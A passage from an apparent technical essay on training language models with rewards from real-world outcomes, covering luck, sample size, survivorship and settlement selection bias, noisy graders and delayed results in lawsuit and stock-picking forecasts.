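| Settlement | 60% | Strengthens the better prediction |
| Loss | 25% | Strengthens the worse prediction |
| Win | 15% | None, because all four rollouts score 0 |

On average training still moves in the right direction, but a quarter of such cases push it the wrong way.

GRPO learns nothing from a case when its rollouts agree. Rollouts disagree mostly in uncertain cases, where a single ruling is least reliable. A trainer who used only cases with a near-certain outcome to avoid the noise would therefore lose most of the cases GRPO can learn from.

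Waiting until late in a case does not help much either, because the forecasts don't improve as the record grows. Scoring a forecast at every filing also does little to help. The cases in this study have about eight documents each, but all eight forecasts share one outcome, so if that outcome was a fluke, the model receives eight misleading rewards. Long cases, which supply the most documents, are also the hardest to predict.

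Lera and colleagues regard the 61% as a lower bound on how predictable lawsuits are, because the parties know things that never reach the public record. The builder could tell a model advising him what is in his emails and whether his foreman would testify, but a trainer who has only court records can't include such information in the training questions.

The recorded outcomes are also sometimes wrong. Many parties settle privately and then have the case dismissed, and these dismissals look the same as any others in the court record. Lera and colleagues count such cases as plaintiff losses. If the homeowner privately pays the builder $55,000 and the builder drops the case, a model that predicted the builder would lose gets the full reward.

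The error could be large. An earlier study of two federal districts found a settlement rate of about two-thirds, roughly double the 34% here. If two-thirds were also the true rate in this sample, about three-quarters of the recorded losses would be settlements. That is an extreme assumption, because state courts handle many routine claims that nobody contests, but even a much smaller error would train a model to underrate claims that end in a payment. The sample also doesn't represent disputes in general, since many people settle before filing or never sue.

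### Predicting the votes of Supreme Court justices

The US Supreme Court hears few cases, but each one provides up to nine votes to score. A model's accuracy on votes can differ widely from its accuracy on cases. Suppose the model predicts that an appeal will succeed by 5 votes to 4, but one justice it expected to support the appeal votes against it, so the appeal fails. The model got eight of nine votes right, so a reward equal to the share of votes predicted correctly would be 0.89, even though the client who relied on the prediction lost. If the appeal instead succeeds by 9 to 0, the same prediction gets only five votes right and the reward is 0.56, even though the model predicted the outcome correctly.

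Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, trained a language model on fifteen years of the Court's decisions, filings and oral arguments, and tested it on the term that began in October 2024. The model correctly predicted 74% of votes and 82% of case outcomes. The leading forecasting contest for human predictors reported 80% accuracy on votes and 76% on case outcomes for the same term.

A fair baseline for these figures is to predict that the petitioner always wins, which takes no legal knowledge. The petitioner is the side that lost in the lower court and asked for a review. The Supreme Court chooses most of its own cases and tends to pick decisions that it goes on to overturn, so in recent decades petitioners have won roughly two-thirds of the time. Earlier algorithms that predicted about 70% of cases correctly were barely better than this baseline. Stiglitz's 82% is a clear improvement,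 but the Court decides only about 60 argued cases a term, so the model's lead over the human forecasters amounts to three or four cases. Stiglitz urges caution about the sample size.

He also reports that the model is well calibrated, so outcomes given a 75% probability happen about 75% of the time. That would be more useful to a client than just a prediction of who wins. But part of the model's accuracy comes from oral argument, which happens long after the client has paid for the appeal, so even a forecast free of leakage can come too late to help the client decide whether to appeal. The model also learns how particular justices vote, and some of what it has learned stops being useful when one of them retires.

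In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested four general-purpose models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4) on every argued case of the following term. They found some predictions surprisingly accurate but concluded that the usual measures overstated the models' ability. Much of the accuracy on individual votes came from the justices' ordinary ideological alignment rather than from analysis of the case. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow technical grounds. Newer models may do better, but accuracy on votes alone would not show whether they had learned more law or only the justices' voting blocs.

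Simple rules like these cause problems in training as well as in testing. With a reward of 1 for naming the winner, a model that always answers "the petitioner wins" earns about 0.67 per case without reading anything. Subtracting the rule's score from the reward would not discourage this, because GRPO cancels out the subtraction, as it does with a market benchmark. If a client who won in the lower court asked whether to defend the appeal, such a model would tell her that she would lose, whatever the merits of her case.

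## Luck: how many outcomes it takes to detect skill

The saver's manufacturer beat the index by 3 points. Perhaps the model read the company's accounts well, or perhaps a rival's factory burned down. Statisticians describe such a result as a sum:

outcome = skill + noise

Skill is the average excess return that this kind of advice would earn over many picks. Noise is the rest of each pick's excess return, and it averages zero. The signal-to-noise ratio is the skill divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Suppose a model's picks beat the index by an average of 2 percentage points a year, and a single share's yearly excess return has a standard deviation of 30 points. The ratio is then 2/30, or about 0.07. If returns follow a bell curve, this model beats the index with about 53% of its picks, compared with 50% for a model with no skill.

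Real funds are almost as hard to judge. In *Sorting Luck From Skill*, Swedroe reports an analysis by Cornell in which about 92% of the variation in performance between funds was random noise. By that estimate, a fund that beat its peers by 10 points this year should beat them by about 0.8 points next year.

### Years of returns

The usual test of a yearly record is the t-statistic, the average result divided by the uncertainty in that average:

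t = average excess return ÷ (standard deviation ÷ √years) = information ratio × √years

The information ratio is the average excess return divided by its standard deviation. Researchers usually want a t-statistic of at least 2, because luck alone produces a value above 2 or below -2 only about 5% of the time.

Suppose the model recommends a list of shares each year, and the list beats the index by 2 points on average with a standard deviation of 4. The information ratio is 0.5, so the expected t-statistic reaches 2 after 16 years. Even then, about half of all models this good would fall short of 2 through bad luck. The model needs 31 years of results for an 80% chance of reaching 2.

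| Information ratio | Years for t to reach 2 on average | Years for an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 64 | 126 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 31 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |

The short rows are a little optimistic, since a test on very few years needs a t above 2.

Detecting skill takes just as many years if the price is read every week instead of every year. There are 52 times as many observations, but the ratio for a single week is smaller by a factor of √52, and the two effects cancel. A short horizon like the one in *Trading-R1* helps only if the model makes a new judgment each week that has its own chance of being right.

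### How many rulings

For court cases, the simplest question is whether a model that names the winner 60% of the time is better than a coin. A trainer might want a test that wrongly credits a coin with a difference only 5% of the time, and that recognises a true 60% predictor 80% of the time. The number of independent cases it needs is:

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

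The multipliers 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the 5% and the 80%. The gap between the two accuracies is squared in the denominator, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of cases needed.

A coin flip is also too weak a baseline. Stiglitz's Supreme Court model predicted 82% of outcomes correctly. It takes about 66 cases, or roughly one term, to show that the model beats the rule of always predicting a win for the petitioner. Showing that it was better than the human forecasters, who got 76% right, would take roughly 370 cases, or more than six terms, if we treat their figure as exact.

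### Why a thousand picks can count as five

A trainer who can't wait 16 years can score many shares at once. But shares rise and fall together, so a thousand picks made in the same month are closer to a few observations repeated many times. If n outcomes have an average correlation of c with one another, their average is as uncertain as the average of this many independent ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × c)

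| Average correlation | 100 picks | 1,000 picks | 10,000 picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 91 | 99 |
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The effective number can never exceed 1/c, however many picks the trainer adds. At a correlation of 0.2, the ten-thousandth pick is worth nothing.

Subtracting a benchmark helps because much of the correlation comes from market-wide movements. If the subtraction lowers c from 0.2 to 0.01, a thousand picks count as 91 independent picks instead of 5. The remaining correlation comes mostly from shared exposure to an industry or a style.

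GRPO's comparison within a group removes the market's movement but not this remainder. Suppose technology shares do unusually well in March. In every question dated March, rollouts that name a technology share will tend to beat rollouts that name a supermarket. A thousand such questions will push the model towards technology, but their rewards all reflect the same good month.

Overlapping horizons cause the same problem over time. If a trainer scores a ten-day return every day, each score shares nine of its ten days with the next. A year of about 250 such scores provides about as much information as 25 non-overlapping ones.

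Lawsuit outcomes can be correlated too, though they look more independent than share returns. If 300 builders sue over the same contract clause and a higher court then rules on the clause, the 300 dispositions give the trainer little more than one independent observation. Turtel and colleagues' forecasting questions were about largely unrelated events, which may partly explain why a few thousand were enough to produce a clear improvement.

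### How uncertain a Sharpe ratio is

The Sharpe ratios in backtests are uncertain too, because the average return and its standard deviation are both estimates from a limited record. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, worked out how large the resulting error is. For independent returns, the standard error of a ratio S computed from n periods is about:

√((1 + S²/2) ÷ n)

If a fund has an observed annual Sharpe ratio of 1 over ten years of monthly returns, its monthly ratio is 0.29, with a standard error of 0.093. The annual standard error is 0.32, so the 95% range for the true annual ratio runs from about 0.4 to 1.6.

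*AlphaQuanter* reports a ratio of 0.65 for the larger model and 0.57 for buying and holding, over only six months. If these are annual ratios, each has a standard error of about 1.4. Some of that error cancels in the comparison because the two strategies traded the same shares in the same months, but a gap of 0.08 is still far too small to distinguish from luck.

The formula also assumes that one month's return has no bearing on the next. Analysts usually convert a monthly ratio to an annual one by multiplying by √12, but Lo showed that this is correct only in special circumstances. When good months tend to follow good months, a year's returns vary more than the monthly figures suggest. Lo found that multiplying by √12 could overstate a hedge fund's annual ratio by as much as 65%, and that correcting the error could change the rankings of funds dramatically. *Standard errors of risk and performance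 estimators for serially dependent returns* reports that the usual standard errors are often much too small even when the correlation between successive returns looks slight.

### Luck among fund managers

Professional fund managers have decades of public records, which are the best evidence of how much skill exists in choosing shares. In *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, Fama and French (2010) studied 3,156 actively managed US share funds from January 1984 to September 2006. They estimated each fund's alpha and its t-statistic. Alpha is the fund's average return beyond what a passive portfolio with the same broad exposures would have earned.

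Then they simulated a history in which nobody had any skill. They subtracted each fund's estimated alpha from its returns, drew 273 months at random from the record, and estimated every fund's alpha again. They did this 10,000 times, each time using the same months for every fund, which kept the correlation between funds intact.

| t-statistic of alpha | No-skill simulations | Real funds, after expenses | Real funds, before expenses |
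|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 5% of funds fall below | −1.71 | −2.84 | −2.19 |
| Median fund | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| Best 5% of funds exceed | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |

Before expenses, the best funds did better than luck would explain and the worst did worse, so some managers have skill and others have negative skill. After expenses, even the cutoff for the top 5% of funds was lower than it would be if every manager had just enough skill to cover costs. Chicago Booth's *Measuring Chance* reports that Fama and French expect low-cost index funds to do about as well as the top 3% of active funds.

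They estimated that true alpha before expenses varies between funds with a standard deviation of about 1.25% a year. A model with the 2-point advantage in the examples above would therefore rank among roughly the best 5% of managers. A manager with an alpha of 1.25% and yearly noise of 5 points has an information ratio of 0.25 and would need 64 years to reach a t-statistic of 2.

Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, found that Fama and French's test was too weak to detect some skilled managers. Fama and French included funds with as few as eight months of returns, and a random draw of months sometimes left such a fund with even fewer. Very short records produce extreme t-statistics by chance, so the simulated lucky funds looked better than they should have, which made real skill harder to detect. An earlier study by Kosowski and colleagues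 found skill too easily. After correcting the test, Harvey and Liu reached a conclusion between those of the two studies.

The amount of skill a study finds also depends on whether its method accounts for correlation between funds. *New Evidence on Mutual Fund Performance* (2016) tested UK share funds with one method that ignores this correlation and one that keeps it. The first gave narrower ranges for luck, and 5% of managers beat them before fees, while none did under the second. After fees, the average manager failed to outperform under either method.

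### What a two-week trading contest can show

Language models have much shorter records. In Alpha Arena, the startup Nof1 had eight leading models trade US technology shares for two weeks under each of four sets of rules, giving each model $10,000 each time. Business Standard reported in 2026 that the models together lost about a third of their capital, and only six of the 32 results were profitable.

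Over two weeks, a model with an information ratio of 0.5 has a 54% chance of beating the index, and even a model with a ratio of 2 has only about a 65% chance. The contest therefore can't rank the models by skill. Grok 4.20 had the best single result, but the best of 32 results would look good by luck alone.

It is less clear whether the contest shows that the models trade badly. If each result were an independent coin flip, six or fewer profits out of 32 would happen about once in 3,700 contests. But the models traded the same kind of shares for only two weeks at a time, so their results were probably correlated. At an average correlation of 0.3, the 32 results carry about as much information as three independent ones, and three losing flips in a row are not unusual. The true correlation may well be lower, since Claude mostly bet on rising prices in the latest run while Gemini was willing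 to bet on falling ones. Counting profits instead of excess returns also mixes the market's movement into the score.

The number of trades is better evidence, because luck has very little effect on trading costs. Under the same instructions, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418. Suppose each trade moves $5,000 and costs 0.05%, or $2.50. Grok would pay $395 and Qwen $3,545, more than a third of its starting money, regardless of how the shares performed. Detecting and penalizing such frequent trading doesn't require 16 years of data.

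Other contests have similar results. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 of them and found at least one profitable model in each, but the median model made money in only two. Its author, Jim Moran, considers most of the contests too short and noisy for firm conclusions. They do have an advantage over backtests, because the outcomes of live trades can't be in a model's training data.

Counting correct forecasts gives a clearer signal of skill than counting profits. In a benchmark run by the investment firm Intelligent Alpha, ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025. About 59 independent forecasts are enough to distinguish 68% accuracy from coin flipping, though a fairer comparison is with a model that always gives the more common answer.

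### What luck does to training

Training makes a small change to the model after every group of rollouts. These changes only need to add up to a change in the right direction, so training doesn't require confidence that any particular answer was skilled.

If the noise averages zero for every answer, it doesn't change the average update. Suppose careful reading of company accounts improves a pick by 2 points, and each pick has independent noise of 30 points. The trainer compares one careful rollout with one careless rollout on each question. The expected difference in reward is 2 points, the same as without noise. But the careful rollout gets the higher reward only 52% of the time, so almost half the updates reinforce the careless rollout.

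| Independent questions so far | Chance that the total push favours careful reading |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52% |
| 100 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 93% |
| 1,800 | 98% |

This is exact when the trainer skips GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. Noise increases that standard deviation, so dividing by it shrinks the useful part of each update. If the real differences between rollouts have a standard deviation of 2 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 30, the useful part shrinks to about a fifteenth of its noise-free size.

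Noise does lasting harm when the trainer runs out of new outcomes and reuses old ones. Suppose the trainer goes through 500 past picks 100 times. That makes 50,000 scores, but each pass repeats the same luck, so the luck accumulates instead of cancelling out. If a drug company happened to double in March 2024, every pass strengthens the answer "buy" to that question. A large model can learn to recognise the company and the date, and answer without using the accounts. Sun and colleagues warned about this memorising. A trainer can detect it by testing on later dates, where a model that has only memorised past winners does no better than chance.

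### Faulty graders and lucky rulings

Two analyses from 2026 examine GRPO with unreliable rewards. Both assume that each answer is truly right or wrong and that the grader sometimes marks it incorrectly.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the result depends on one number:

J = share of right answers marked right − share of wrong answers marked right

A perfect grader has a J of 1 and a random one has a J of 0. In one mathematical model, training improves the answers if J is above zero and makes them worse if it is below. When J is above zero, noise slows learning but doesn't change where it ends up. At J = 0.5, for example, training takes about twice as many steps as with a perfect grader.

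In one experiment, a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, was trained on 10,239 programming problems with some of the grades flipped at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the test problems.

| J | Right answers marked wrong | Wrong answers marked right | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% |
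| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

The change of direction at zero is striking. The evidence that noisy training eventually catches up is weaker, because the runs lasted only 1,410 steps and the noisy ones were still behind at the end. Rad and colleagues leave the question open.

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, conclude more pessimistically that noise leaves the model permanently worse. The two results are compatible because El Mansouri and colleagues assume a fixed penalty for drifting from the original model, while Rad and colleagues set that penalty to zero in their experiments. With a penalty, training stops where the pull of the reward balances the pull back towards the original model. Noise weakens only the pull of the reward, so training stops closer to the original model.

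El Mansouri and colleagues also offer a correction for grading errors. If the grader marks 20% of wrong answers right and 30% of right answers wrong, the trainer replaces a reward of 1 with 1.6 and a reward of 0 with −0.4. A right answer then earns 1 on average and a wrong one earns 0. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel this change, so the trainer must also estimate what the standard deviation would have been without noise. A version of the correction for training without that division raised one small model's accuracy on school mathematics from 52.5% to 59.2%, with a real, imperfect reward model as the grader.

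A lucky ruling resembles a faulty grade in some ways. The builder has a 70% chance of winning, so we can treat "he will win" as the right answer. That prediction earns the reward 70% of the time, while "he will lose" earns it 30% of the time, so J is 0.4 and training should move towards "he will win".

The comparison fails because the court's ruling applies to every rollout at once. Rad and colleagues flip each rollout's grade separately, so the errors partly cancel within a group. With eight rollouts, four on each side, separate flips at these rates would push the model the wrong way in about 6% of groups, compared with 30% of the time for a single ruling. The trainer therefore has to average across many different cases, because if the builder loses, J for his case is −1 every time the trainer reuses it.

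The correction doesn't work for lucky rulings either. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates on a fifth of their problems, for which they had the correct answers. Lawsuits have no such answer key, and the "error rate" in the builder's case is his 30% chance of losing, which the model is supposed to work out. Their method also covers only right-or-wrong rewards, so it doesn't apply directly to returns measured in points.

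The correction fits better where the record itself is wrong, as when court files list a private settlement as a dismissal and a researcher counts it as a loss. A trainer could ask the parties in a sample of dismissed cases what happened, estimate how often the label is false, and adjust the rewards. But El Mansouri and colleagues used one pair of error rates for all questions, and private settlements are probably more common when the claim is strong. A single average rate would then correct too little for clients with the strongest claims.

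## Survivorship and selection: outcomes that are never seen

Averaging over many outcomes removes luck only if the outcomes a trainer can see resemble the hidden ones, and often they don't. Price files may leave out companies that failed, court records contain no verdict for a dispute that settled, and a client who follows advice not to sue never learns what a judge would have decided. More data from the same source doesn't help, because the same kinds of cases are missing from it.

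### Companies and funds that disappear

Survivorship bias is the error of judging from records that lack the funds, firms or cases that dropped out. Suppose a model recommends ten shares that have each fallen 80%, and a client puts $1,000 into each. Over the next year, three become worthless when their companies go bankrupt, and the other seven rise by 30% on average. The client loses $900, or 9%. But if the trainer starts from a list of companies that still trade today, the three bankrupt ones are missing and the record shows a gain of 30%. If the index rose 8% and the reward is the return minus the index's return, the model receives +22 points when it should receive −17. Training on such rewards teaches the model to recommend whatever has fallen most.

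The same error can enter through a single rollout. If one of four rollouts names a company with no later price and the program skips it, the worst answer goes unpenalized. Giving it a reward of zero isn't much better, because zero means the share matched the index. The reward calculation needs the amount a shareholder finally received, which is close to nothing in most bankruptcies but can be more than the last market price if a rival bought the company.

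Mutual funds offer good measurements of survivorship bias because researchers have rebuilt the records of funds that closed. *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance* (Elton, Gruber and Blake, 1995) followed every fund that existed at the end of 1976, and used the merger terms to calculate the return when one fund absorbed another. *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, 2002) covered 2,071 US share funds from 1962 to 1995. The 725 funds that had disappeared by the end of that period had lagged the survivors by about 4% a year.

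Using only surviving funds overstated average performance by 0.07% a year in one-year samples, but by about 1% in samples longer than 15 years. The bias grows because funds seem to close after several poor years, so a short sample often ends before poor performance leads to a closure. A trainer who uses a longer price history to reduce the effect of luck makes this bias worse, unless the history includes the failures. An error of 1% a year is also large compared with the differences in real skill between funds, which Fama and French estimate have a standard deviation of about 1.25%.

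*Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* (Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues, 1992) showed that past returns can even seem to predict future ones when failed funds are missing from the data. Suppose 100 low-risk funds gain or lose 5% a year and 100 high-risk funds gain or lose 30%, each on a coin flip, and any fund that loses 30% closes. After two years, about 25 high-risk funds remain, all of which gained 30% in both years. Among the survivors, the funds with the highest returns in the first year also had the highest returns in the second, although no manager had any skill. A trainer using the survivors' returns would reward the model for recommending high-risk funds.

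The direction of the error depends on when funds close. If a fund closes only after two bad years in a row, a survivor with a bad first year must have had a better second year, so poor performers seem to recover. Carhart and colleagues found less evidence of lasting performance among survivors than among all funds, which fits this pattern better.

Including closed funds can cause an error in the other direction. Some funds close after bad luck, so their records stop before the luck can even out. Linnainmaa (2010), in *Reverse Survivorship Bias*, estimated that this makes the average fund's alpha look about 1% a year too low. For the same reason, a trainer who abandons model versions after a bad month will underrate them when comparing the records of all versions.

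### Disputes that settle

Priest and Klein's *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) proposed a model of which disputes reach trial. Klerman and Lee's *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025) explains how the model works.

Imagine placing every dispute on a line according to how far the defendant's conduct fell short of what the law requires. One point on the line is the decision standard, and the plaintiff wins every case at or above it. Both sides know the standard, but each estimates the position of their own case with some error. From that estimate, each side works out the probability that the plaintiff would win. A trial costs more than a settlement, so both sides gain from a deal unless the plaintiff is much more optimistic than the defendant. They go to trial if:

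plaintiff's estimate − defendant's estimate > (trial costs − settlement costs) ÷ amount at stake

The costs are totals for both sides. Suppose the builder claims $100,000 and a trial would cost him and the homeowner each $12,500 more than settling. They go to trial if their estimates differ by more than 25 percentage points. In each row below, the builder places the case higher on the line than the homeowner does, by one standard deviation of the estimation error.

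| Claim | Builder's estimate | Homeowner's estimate | Least the builder would accept | Most the homeowner would pay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 16% | 2% | $3,500 | $14,500 | Settlement |
| Close | 50% | 16% | $37,500 | $28,500 | Trial |
| Strong | 98% | 84% | $85,500 | $96,500 | Settlement |

The same disagreement about the facts produces a gap of 34 points near the standard but only 14 points further away, so tried cases cluster near the standard. If both sides estimated almost perfectly, only the closest cases would go to trial. About half of those would fall on each side of the standard, so plaintiffs would win about 50% of trials however strong the typical claim was.

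A model trained only on rulings from such a world would learn that most disputes are close to a coin flip. It might give the builder a 55% chance of winning a strong claim, one the homeowner would pay $90,000 to settle. If the model could see everything the parties knew, it could learn what separates strong claims from close ones, but court files leave out much of that information. Rulings also omit settlement amounts, which the builder needs to judge an offer.

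The 50% prediction has held up less well than the idea that tried cases are unusual. Klerman and Lee proved in 2016 that the prediction follows from the model's assumptions as the parties' errors shrink to zero, but in actual litigation those errors are far from zero. Judges also decide many cases on motions without a trial, and the US settlement rate is nearer two-thirds than the 99% that Priest and Klein inferred from a 1% trial rate. In other countries it is often 20% or lower.

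The prediction also requires both sides to have the same amount at stake. A doctor accused of malpractice may lose her reputation as well as the damages, which should lower the patients' win rate at trial. And if doctors know whether they made a mistake but patients don't, doctors at fault will tend to accept settlement offers, so the trials will mostly involve doctors who did nothing wrong. Shavell (1996) showed that any win rate is possible in a model with this kind of private information. In *Toward a taxonomy of disputes*, Siegelman and Waldfogel (1999) tested Priest and Klein's model on trial rates and win rates together and found that it fitted four of six types of case.

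Direct comparisons of settled and tried cases are rare, but Klerman and Lee describe several. In one, Studdert and Mello asked experts to review malpractice claims. Of the claims that involved a medical error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of those that didn't. If there were 100 claims of each type and juries always reached the right verdict, patients would win 10 of 33 trials, or 30%, even though half of all the claims were valid. A model trained on those verdicts would be too discouraging to patients in general.

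The opposite happened in private criminal prosecutions in the thirteenth century. For a time, judges ignored settlements and took a jury's verdict anyway. Juries found 82% of defendants guilty in cases the parties had not settled, but only 37% in settled cases. A third study, of contingent-fee cases in New York City, found almost no difference between the average settlement and the expected award at trial. A trainer therefore can't apply the same correction to every area of law. They could instead have experts review a sample of settled files, as Studdert and Mello did, and compare the experts' ratings with the model's forecasts.

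The clearest cases don't always settle. In the civil lawsuits that Lera and colleagues studied, about a quarter of the most predictable filings came from cases that settled. The share rose to more than half at low to intermediate uncertainty and fell to about a third for the least predictable filings. Defendants with no case may fail to respond, and judges may dismiss hopeless claims early. Part of this pattern follows from how the researchers measured uncertainty, but it still suggests that court judgments overrepresent both very easy and very hard disputes.

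### Claims that nobody brings

Suppose a model advises 60 people not to sue, and 55 follow the advice, so no court rules on their claims. The other five sue anyway, perhaps because they have evidence the model wasn't given, and three win. Judging by the court rulings alone, the advice was right in only two of five cases, even if it would have been right in 50 of all 60.

The trainer has to decide how to score the other 55. If the trainer leaves them out, the model learns about the advice "don't sue" only from people who ignored it. Scoring them zero is worse if a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0, because suing then never scores lower than staying out of court. A claim with a 10% chance of success scores 0.1 on average, so training favours suing.

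Measuring the reward in money removes that incentive. If suing costs $25,000 and has a 10% chance of winning $100,000, the average reward for suing is −$15,000, and the reward for not suing is zero. But the trainer still needs to know that the chance is 10%, and rulings are available only for claims that somebody thought worth bringing.

Whether someone sues depends on the person as well as the claim. *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis* models this choice by assuming that individuals differ more than companies in how burdensome they find litigation. If that is right, people who find suing easy will bring weaker claims than cautious people would. A model trained on their cases could underrate the claim of a cautious client who asks about suing.

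### The best of many worthless strategies

Trainers can also hide outcomes by trying many versions of a model and reporting only the best. The t-statistic of a strategy with no skill varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. The more such strategies a trainer tries, the higher the best t-statistic is likely to be.

| Independent strategies with no skill | Expected t-statistic of the best |
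|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |

Suppose a trainer compares five reward formulas and runs each with four random seeds, which are the starting numbers for the random choices in training. Each run saves five checkpoints, or copies of the model at different stages. If the resulting 100 candidates were independent, the best would be expected to pass the usual threshold of 2 even if none had any skill. Checkpoints from the same run behave alike, so the effective number of candidates is smaller, but selection still favours lucky ones.

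Choosing the best of even three candidates can noticeably inflate its measured return. Deng and colleagues compared three thresholds for a large price move and kept the one with the highest return. If the three were equally good and their results independent, the best would be expected to beat their true average by about 0.85 standard errors through luck alone.

The simplest remedy is to choose the best candidate using one period's results and test it once on a later period. If the trainer picks another candidate after seeing the later result, the later period has become part of the selection too.

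David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed a correction for this, the deflated Sharpe ratio. It starts with the Sharpe ratio that the best of N worthless strategies would be expected to reach:

S₀ = s × [0.42 × z(1 − 1/N) + 0.58 × z(1 − 1/(2.718 × N))]

Here s is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all the candidates, and z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. For 100 candidates, the part in brackets is 2.53. The next step compares the best observed ratio S with S₀:

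d = (S − S₀) × √(T − 1) ÷ √(1 − skewness × S + (kurtosis − 1) × S²/4)

T is the number of returns in the record. Skewness measures how lopsided the returns are, and kurtosis measures how common extreme returns are. A bell curve has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. The deflated Sharpe ratio is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of d, so it is a probability.

Suppose the best of 100 candidates has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.2 over 60 months, or about 0.35 per month, and its returns follow a bell curve. If no candidate has skill, the candidates' monthly Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of about 0.13, which gives an S₀ of 0.33 per month, or 1.13 per year. The deflated Sharpe ratio is then about 56%. If the trainer had tested only one strategy, S₀ would be zero and the probability would be 99.5%.

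The correction works only if the trainer knows how many candidates there were. If nobody recorded the failed runs, the count is too low and the winner looks better than it should.

### Twenty years of trading, with the failures included

Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, built a backtest called FINSABER to reduce these biases. Earlier tests of trading systems based on language models lasted between three months and two years, and several covered fewer than ten stocks. FINSABER covers 2004 to 2024. For each test window, it selects stocks from the S&P 500 as it stood at the time, including companies that were later delisted.

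Li and colleagues tested two systems, FinMem and FinAgent, which use a language model to decide each day whether to buy, sell or hold a share. FinMem's developers had reported that it gained 61.8% trading Tesla over six months in which the share fell 20.5%. When Li and colleagues repeated the test, FinMem gained 19.9% with GPT-4o-mini and 5.3% with the larger GPT-4o.

Over the full 20 years, both systems had lower Sharpe ratios than buying and holding the same shares. One set of tests used five random shares in each window, and another used shares that had recently risen. ARIMA is an older statistical method that forecasts prices from past prices.

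| Strategy | Random shares: Sharpe ratio | Random shares: yearly return | Recent winners: Sharpe ratio | Recent winners: yearly return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 0.32 | 6.7% | 0.38 | 9.9% |
| ARIMA | 0.26 | 6.9% | 0.54 | 13.3% |
| FinMem | −0.25 | −0.1% | 0.03 | 3.6% |
| FinAgent | 0.09 | 4.5% | 0.10 | 14.0% |

FinAgent earned the highest return on recent winners. Its estimated alpha there was 6.6% a year, but the p-value was 0.35, so a strategy with no skill could easily have produced a result this large. The differences between buy-and-hold and the two systems look much more certain, with p-values of about 0.01 or less. Those p-values may be too low if the tests treated shares from the same window as independent.

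Choosing shares with hindsight can also raise buy-and-hold returns considerably. Tesla, Netflix, Amazon and Microsoft, the four shares in the short test, returned between 11% and 38% a year on average over the longer period, compared with 6.7% for randomly chosen members of the index. Holding a share takes no trading skill, so much of the gap probably comes from testing on companies already known to have succeeded.

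FinAgent and FinMem were both too cautious when markets rose and too aggressive when they fell. In years when the index gained at least 20%, buy-and-hold had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.61, compared with 0.12 for FinAgent and −0.19 for FinMem. In years when it lost at least 20%, the ratios were −0.28 for buy-and-hold, −0.38 for FinAgent and −0.97 for FinMem. FinMem also traded far more, and its commission ratio was five to nine times FinAgent's.

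Some of these years may have been in the models' pretraining data, which should have helped them. But GPT-4o is an old model by 2026 standards, and both systems prompt a general model instead of training one on market returns. The results are therefore stronger evidence against short, selective backtests than against outcome rewards. In an article in Mint, Mihai Cucuringu, one of the researchers, accepts that future models may work better in changing markets, but says the larger models the team tested did not reliably beat the smaller ones.

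## Delay: waiting for results or replaying old ones

A trainer can't reward advice for its result until that result is in. A trade suggested for the coming week has a result in days, but the 60-year-old saver's retirement plan may take 25 years to succeed or fail.

Lawsuits fall in between. According to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's official site, civil cases in the year to June 2026 took a median of 6.9 months from filing to disposition, but 33.7 months from filing to trial. Even the two fastest federal courts took a median of 16.4 and 17.9 months to bring a civil case to trial in 2025, as Tata (2026) reports in *2 'Rocket Dockets' And The Rules That Propel Them*. An appeal adds to the wait. U.S. Courts' *Table C-5* breaks down the cases that ended in the year to September 2025:

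| How far the case got | Cases | Median months |
|---|---|---|
| No court action | 52,285 | 5.1 |
| Court action, but no pretrial conference | 276,057 | 18.8 |
| Pretrial conference | 25,439 | 15.9 |
| Trial | 1,462 | 30.7 |

Slow cases also distort the early results. If a trainer collects forecasts on lawsuits filed this January and scores whatever has ended by December, nearly all the scores will come from quick settlements and dismissals. Scores from trials would arrive only two or three years later.

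### Delay and the number of results

Results can be plentiful even when they take a long time to arrive. More than 355,000 federal civil cases ended in that year, so a trainer willing to wait would eventually receive a steady supply. Market returns provide fewer independent results because all the picks made in one month depend on the same stretch of market history.

| Horizon | Separate periods per year | Years to collect 100 periods |
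|---|---|---|
| 10 trading days | 25 | 4 |
| One year | 1 | 100 |
| Ten years | 0.1 | 1,000 |

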